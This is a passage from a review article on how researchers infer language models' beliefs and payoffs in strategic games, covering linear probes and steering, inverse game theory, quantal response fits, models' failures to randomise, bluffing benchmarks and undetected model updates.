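Steering tests whether a decoded belief influences the choice. The researchers add a multiple of the probe's weights to the hidden state and check whether the model's move changes. In the three-number example, adding three times the weights raises the probe's reading from 57 to 82 percent. The reading must rise, by arithmetic, but the move will change only if later layers respond to the same direction.

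In the A-or-B games, steering the model towards a different opponent strategy brought its play closer to its play against an opponent with that strategy in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50 percent. Steering also did no better than chance in The Chameleon, where the researchers again used the cruder method for the secret word.

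Other researchers have found much stronger effects when they steered something closer to a preference or a style of play. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B under prompts to be generous and prompts to be selfish, then used the difference to steer the model in other games. In a game about trusting a partner with money, the model invested 16.4 percent of its funds without steering, 43.2 percent when steered towards generosity and 2.8 percent when steered the other way. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that steering towards altruism raised the average gift to another player from 15 dollars to as much as 55. Steering away from altruism had weaker and less consistent effects.

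In the game The Chameleon, language models that know the secret word tend to give it away. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, found that GPT-5 players in this role lost all 100 games against a GPT-5 chameleon, although they could have won 23 percent by ignoring the word. Steering Llama 3.1 70B to be more secretive cut the share of caught chameleons that guessed the word from 86 to 48 percent, while telling it to be cryptic cut the share only to 68 percent.

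These directions come from contrasts between ways of behaving, so it is not surprising that they change behaviour. A belief probe, however, is fitted to match facts about the game, and the fitting does not select for weights that affect the model's moves.

### How a good fit can mislead

A payoff or belief inferred from a model's choices can therefore be wrong even when it fits those choices well. Suppose a language model picks A 90 percent of the time when A is worth one point more, but picks B only 60 percent of the time when B is worth one point more. A quantal response model fits both figures exactly if it adds about 0.69 points to the payoff for A. If the experimenter had always used A for cooperation, a preference for the letter A would look like a preference for cooperating.

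Beliefs are even harder to recover. In the lopsided Matching Pennies game, Heads is the Matcher's best response whenever the Opponent picks Heads more than a third of the time, so a Matcher that always picks Heads might believe that the Opponent does so 34 percent of the time or 99 percent of the time.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) gives a real example of a misleading fit. Llama 3 8B cooperated in only 2 percent of rounds when the prompt called the game the Prisoner's Dilemma, almost exactly the Nash equilibrium. When the prompt described the same payoffs as a neutral task, the model cooperated in every round with greedy decoding and in about half with sampling. Its defection therefore depended on how the prompt presented the game, so the payoffs alone don't explain it.

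Three larger models cooperated in every round when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the options were renamed "Circle" and "Square", their cooperation rates fell to between 36 and 52 percent, so they had been responding largely to the original words. Inside the 8B model, one direction controlled the choice. Fixing its value at one layer moved the probability of cooperating anywhere from 0 to 92.5 percent. But repeating the search with new prompts produced a different direction, which had little effect under the same test.

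A model may also choose well without the belief that a theorist would attribute to it. In the three-step version of Sobotka and colleagues' experiment, the opponent's type was hardest to decode, yet Llama chose the best response 94 percent of the time when the prompt included the payoffs. The researchers suggest that the model may have worked from the past moves and payoffs without identifying the type. The test may also have been too easy, because in their sample prompt each type's equilibrium strategy makes A and B equally profitable for the model, so either would be a best response.

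### Information a network may not use

A network can contain information that does not affect its choices. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, adds that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with its target. For example, a probe for parts of speech might rely on how common each word is.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe for whether a statement is true can decode from Gemma 2 9B with what affects the model's answers. They split the hidden state into thousands of features and ranked them by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features at the top of both lists changed up to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that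 mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random ones.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that they use "belief" to mean the most accurate estimate a linear probe can find when the model makes its choice, whether or not the model uses that estimate. Every later part of the network starts by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so it can access this information. If the model still plays badly, it has failed to turn available information into good moves.

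This reply preserves the finding about wasted information, but it drops part of what "belief" usually means in game theory, where a player's choice responds to its belief. If the decoded estimate doesn't guide the choice, the model may be choosing in some other way, rather than best-responding badly to a belief.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty with a single agent in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid with a key and a locked door, and analysed 3,194 decisions. They used a probe to decode the model's beliefs about its position, and inferred from its moves the value it placed on each position. After the model reasoned, its moves fitted these beliefs and values better, with the average loss falling from 0.467 to 0.268. But the probe's accuracy in finding the model's exact position also fell, from 34.8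 to 13.1 percent, so better knowledge of the position doesn't seem to explain the better fit.

The inferred values are also unreliable. They correctly predicted only 29.2 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four directions.

Steering the hidden state towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. But adding a sentence to the model's reasoning that endorsed its second choice made it switch in at least 62.5 percent of cases, and in every case where it was less sure of its first choice. Okcu and colleagues caution that the failure of their edits doesn't prove that the model ignores the information in its hidden state, since other edits might work.

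### From open models to closed ones

Rounding the weights does not seem to have caused the problems with beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the belief tests on three sizes of Qwen3 at full precision and found only small differences. Versions without instruction training showed much the same pattern. But these models had at most 32 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies can run such probes on closed frontier models.

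The tests of stated beliefs need no access to a model's internals, so the researchers ran them on GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last two could reason before answering, and this helped. Their beliefs were more accurate, they were better at the two-step problem than at the one-step problem, and they mostly lost the preference for a letter. Their updating still got worse over time, but more slowly.

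GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, came close to the best response to its own stated beliefs in games with two options. Following those beliefs exactly would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 percent of those games, but in 28.1 percent of games with three options. The 95 percent figure for the open models therefore does not apply to this closed model.

GPT-5.4 seems to be worse at forming beliefs than at acting on them. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had it play hide-and-seek against programs that try to predict the player's next move. The researchers could read each program's actual prediction and compare it with GPT-5.4's estimate of it. Those estimates had about twice the squared error of a constant guess. When the researchers replaced the estimates with the actual predictions, GPT-5.4 chose the best move in 96.3 percent of decisions, up from 66.7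 percent.

That test covered only 54 decisions, and a simple rule could turn the supplied prediction into the right move. The test was also harder than the A-or-B games, because these opponents adapted to the player and counting their past moves was not enough to predict them. GPT-5.4 may be better than the open models at acting on a belief, or it may simply do well when the prompt contains the belief it needs.

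## When different games fit the same behaviour

Researchers who study a closed model can see its choices but have to infer its payoffs. Inverse game theory addresses this problem by looking for payoffs that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium. Usually many different payoffs would. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a game whose payoffs are the same whatever the players do. No player can gain by switching, so every choice is a best response and the game fits any behaviour.

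Less trivial payoffs can be just as ambiguous. In the lopsided Matching Pennies game, the Opponent picks Heads a third of the time at equilibrium, which leaves the Matcher indifferent between Heads and Tails. The Matcher is still indifferent if we reverse the sign of all its payoffs, which rewards it for mismatching instead of matching. The same frequencies are therefore an equilibrium in both games.

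One response is to recover every set of payoffs that fits. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, work out how many observations this takes when two players draw their moves independently from fixed equilibrium strategies. If play is exactly at equilibrium, recovering the full set can be impossible. For example, if a player never picks option A, A may be worse than B by any amount, but if the player picks A once in a thousand times, A must be exactly as good as B. A hundred observations would miss that choice about 90 percent of the time, so they can hardly distinguish two very different sets of payoffs. Recovery becomes possible if players choose every option they use with at least some minimum probability, or if play only has to be close to equilibrium.

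### Payoff gaps and precision

Quantal response settles whether the Matcher wants to match, because a quantal player picks the better option more often. But under quantal response, a careless player with a lot at stake can behave the same way as a careful player with little at stake. With two options, the log-odds of picking the better one equal the player's precision times the gap between the payoffs, and we can estimate only this product from the player's choices. For example, a gap of 2 with a precision of 0.5 and a gap of 1 with a precision of 1 both give log-odds of 1, so both players pick the better option about 73 percent of the time.

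If precision stays the same across choices, an observer can at least compare the payoff gaps. A player that picks the better option 73 percent of the time in one case and 88 percent in another has log-odds of about 1 and 2, so the second gap is about twice the first.

In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove when quantal play in a zero-sum game identifies the payoffs uniquely. The observer must know the precision, the payoffs must be a weighted sum of known features, and the players' choices must supply enough different equations to determine the weights. If the players have m and n options, their choice frequencies give m + n − 2 equations, so a game where each player has two options can reveal at most two weights.

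Sometimes the equations overlap, leaving too few to determine a player's payoffs. Suppose the unknown weights are how much a player cares about its own points and about its opponent's. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's points are always the negative of the player's own, so however many such games we observe, we can't distinguish a purely selfish player from one that cares equally about its own gain and its opponent's loss. When the equations are insufficient, the method of Liao and colleagues returns a set of possible payoffs.

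In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) assume that the observer knows the overall size of the weights, instead of assuming that the observer knows the precision. They also assume that the players do not choose purely at random. If the assumed size is wrong by a factor of five, the estimated noise is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights are still right. An outsider might therefore learn that a model weighs one thing twice as heavily as another, but not how strongly it weighs either.

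### Whether language models meet the assumptions

These theorems rely on fixed payoffs, independent observations, and play at or near an equilibrium. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) ran an experiment that bears on all three. The table gives the prizes as multiples of a base prize, with Row's prize first.

| | Column picks Left | Column picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
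| Row picks Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8 and the base prize to $10, $100 or $1,000. At equilibrium, Row picks Top half the time whatever k is, because Row's frequency has to keep Column indifferent and Column's prizes don't change with k. Column picks Left with probability 1/k. The players were three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three closed ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

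All six models picked Top in at least 95 percent of replies at k = 8 when they reasoned before answering. This is far from equilibrium, but 96 percent of people in the original experiment also picked Top.

In this game, a quantal player with a fixed precision in Column's position should pick Left less often as the base prize grows. The models did not follow this pattern. At k = 8, Gemma 4 without reasoning picked Left in 21 percent of replies at $10, 40 percent at $100 and 25 percent at $1,000. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five commercial models changed how often they cooperated when the researchers multiplied every payoff by the same number. Quantal response could explain such a change, but not why its size depended strongly on the language of the prompt.

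Independence is easier to arrange, since an experimenter can start a new conversation for every choice. Choices are no longer independent when a model sees its earlier ones. Foster told the models to choose between two options with equal probability, ten times in a row. Gemma 4 picked each option exactly five times in all 48 sequences, whereas a fair coin would do so in about 12.

An average over many prompts can also look like an equilibrium when no single prompt produces one. At k = 2, Gemma 4 in Row's position chose whichever option came first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each option first in half the prompts, so the model chose each option 50 percent of the time overall, as the equilibrium predicts. Shuffling labels and order is common practice. For example, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) draws one of six pairs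 of letters for each trial and reorders the options every round. Shuffling keeps a preference for the first option from biasing the average, but researchers will notice that preference only if they also report the results for each order.

### A neural network inside a video game

We may learn little about a system from a game that fits its behaviour well. A coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time behaves like a quantal player with a payoff gap of 1 and a precision of 1. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees and believed that the room was colder.

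de Wynter (2026), in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, makes a related argument about understanding and morality. De Wynter built and trained a simple neural network inside Age of Empires II, a strategy video game, and proved that the game can in principle carry out any computation. It could therefore run a language model, very slowly, and give the same replies to the same prompts. Observers might still interpret those replies differently, since few people would credit a video game with morality. De Wynter calls the human-like attributes of language models "non-unique" for this reason, and concludes that researchers need explicit criteria for measuring them.

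The paper also argues that an experiment cannot show whether a model has these attributes if it starts by assuming that the model has them or lacks them. According to a summary on the website Summarised Essays (2026), a result that agrees with the assumption is circular, while one that disagrees is uninformative because either the hypothesis or the experiment could be at fault. De Wynter recommends measuring behaviour without treating it as evidence for or against such attributes.

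This is a good objection to saying that a model wants points, but it is weaker against an as-if explanation, which is meant only to predict choices. If a game predicts a language model's replies, it will predict the replies of an exact copy inside Age of Empires equally well. The description is still worth using only if it predicts new behaviour better than a simpler one does. Describing the coin as a player fails this test when someone changes the payoffs, because the coin still lands heads 73 percent of the time. Describing the thermostat as having wants and beliefs also fails, because it predicts nothing that we could not predict from knowing that a switch closes below 20 degrees.

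Goktas and colleagues fitted a game model to Spanish electricity prices and predicted them better than ARIMA, a standard forecasting method that extrapolates from past values and does not model any players. This is evidence that the structure of the game helped, but not that the fitted payoffs were the real ones, because, as they point out, several equilibria can produce the same history of play.

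### Four accounts of one result

The same standard can narrow down the explanations for Foster's results. If Column picked at random, Top would earn Row k/2 − 1 more base prizes than Bottom, which is 0 at k = 2, 1 at k = 4 and 3 at k = 8. Several explanations therefore make the same prediction about Row.

| Account | Row at k = 2 | Row at k = 4 and 8 | Column at k = 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Top half the time | Top half the time | Left 25%, then 12.5% |
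| Row at level 1, Column at level 2 | Indifferent | Always Top | Always Right |
| Goes for its own biggest prize | Indifferent | Always Top | Indifferent |
| Finds the equilibrium, then picks its likelier option | Indifferent | Indifferent | Always Right |

Quantal response equilibrium also predicts more Top as k rises. But if both players have the same precision, it predicts Top at most about 85 percent of the time at k = 8, whatever that precision is, so it cannot explain rates of 95 percent and above.

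In Column's position, four of the six models picked Left less often at k = 4 than at k = 2, but their rates changed by less than 3 percentage points between k = 4 and k = 8. This single drop fits the level-k account better than the Nash equilibrium. It also fits the last account in the table, which has some support from the models' replies. In every reply that Foster sampled from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium and then justified picking one option. When it chose Right in Column's position, it cited Right's larger share in the equilibrium.

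A model's written reasoning may not match its behaviour, so Foster also tested this step without a game. The prompt named two options and told the model to choose one with a stated probability, such as 1/3. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always picked the likelier option, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. A model would therefore fail to play the right mixture even if it knew it.

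Giving the models a random number generator cut their average error in the task with stated probabilities from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. With the generator, Haiku and Luna also came close to the equilibrium in the game, and the size of Row's prize hardly affected how often they picked Top. A level-1 player or a player chasing the biggest prize would have no reason to use a random number, so these two models seem to have lacked a way to randomise, although offering the tool may also have suggested the idea. Gemma 4 used the generator in 98 percent of its decisions at k = 2 but in only 7 percent at higher values of k, where it kept picking Top.

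For Gemma 4, changing one row of prizes could distinguish between two of the remaining accounts. Suppose k is 8 and Bottom pays 5 base prizes whatever Column does. Top still offers the biggest prize, but it averages only 4.5 against a random opponent. A level-1 player should switch to Bottom, while a player chasing the biggest prize should stay with Top.

Another test is whether an explanation fitted to one game predicts behaviour in a new one. Without reasoning and with a base prize of $100, Qwen3.8 picked Top in 49, 67 and 67 percent of replies when k was 2, 4 and 8. If it responds with some noise to an opponent it expects to choose at random, the 67 percent at k = 4 implies log-odds of 0.72 for a payoff gap of 1. At k = 8 the gap is 3, so the log-odds should rise to 2.17, which means picking Top 90 percent of the time. A cruder rule, that the model leans towards the bigger prize by a fixed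 amount whatever its size, predicts the 67 percent that Foster observed.

### Offers between 30 and 40 points

A test can distinguish two explanations only where they predict different behaviour. In the altered ultimatum game of *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, refusing an offer earns 40 points. A model that had memorised how people play would refuse offers below about 30, while a model that calculated its payoff would refuse offers below 40. Only offers between about 30 and 40 can distinguish the two, and seven of nine models never faced one when they played both roles.

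The study therefore also gave twelve open-weight models a fixed list of offers from 10 to 50 points. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason, switched from refusing to accepting where the payoffs required. It refused offers up to 37 in more than 95 percent of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which suggests it was recalling a human threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even taking 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. An overall refusal rate would not have revealed these differences.

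The study also separated changes in presentation from changes in content, such as giving the model a selfish persona. Content changes shifted behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons, and presentation changes in 8 of 71. Some of those eight shifts were large. For example, swapping the order of the two options cut Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by 58 percentage points, which no account based only on payoffs can explain.

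### One number against the theories

Fitted games also need comparison with a non-strategic baseline. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) made this comparison with a bluffing game in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Each of two players sees a secret number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high and decides which claims to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points. A player who catches a bluff takes 4 points from the bluffer, and a player who makes a false accusation gives the other player 2. In the equilibrium they found, players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a higher number. Players therefore bluff in two thirds of the rounds in which they hold a 1, 2 or 3.

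The baseline was a single bluff rate for each model, estimated from 70 percent of the games and used to predict the rest. The last three columns of the table give the typical probability (geometric mean) that each account assigned to what the model did.

| Model | Bluff rate with a 1, 2 or 3 | Single fitted rate | Equilibrium rate of two thirds | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 54% | 54% | 50% |
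| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 55% | 41% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 70% | 36% | 50% |

The equilibrium rate matched the baseline only for models that bluffed about two thirds of the time, and even for those it was wrong about when they bluffed. Haiku bluffed in 50 percent of rounds with a 1, 82 percent with a 2 and 88 percent with a 3, although at equilibrium a player with a 3 never bluffs. Quantal response did no better than a coin toss for most models, but its utilities came from an earlier description of the payoffs, not from the game the models played. It might have done better with the correct payoffs.

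The paper corrects a first version that reported bluffing close to an equilibrium target. Replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, and some reasoning models reached the limit before answering. The software then recorded a default move without warning, which happened in 99.5 percent of Kimi K2's turns in the bluffing game. The default move was never a bluff, so it lowered the average bluffing rate towards the target, which was itself wrong. In an auction used as a control, the default bid was the equilibrium bid, so a model that had not answered at all appeared to bid perfectly.

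### Models that change between tests

All these tests compare a model's behaviour under two conditions, and the comparison fails if the model changes in between. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), developers reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions and write code differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. If an experimenter measures cooperation, raises a payoff and measures cooperation again a month later, the effect of any update in between will look like a response to the payoff. A company can also edit the hidden instructions its chatbot receives before the user's message, and the flight experiments showed that one added sentence can change a model's choices considerably.

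*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often such changes happen. The researchers checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in services running open-weight models. Two providers declined to give details. The method needs token probabilities, which many of the newest closed models no longer return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a test that needs only the text output. It uses prompts on which the model is nearly tied between two tokens, so that even a tiny change to the model can alter which one it produces. The test costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests of this kind.

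Experiments on games are also most vulnerable to model updates when two options are almost equally likely. An update that adds 0.5 to an option's log-odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 62 percent, but a probability of 99 percent only to 99.4 percent. Experimenters can run the two versions of a prompt they are comparing in random order over the same hours, so that an update affects both about equally. They can also repeat a few unchanged prompts throughout the study to check for updates.

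Neither precaution helps once a company withdraws a model. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced the story in their prompt with plain descriptions of the rules, GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate rose from 8 percent to at least 65 percent, while Haiku's stayed near 59 percent. Only the original prompt used the word "bluff", and the plain versions showed the range of legal claims more prominently, so either difference could have caused the rise. Testing them separately would require new runs, but OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o-mini.
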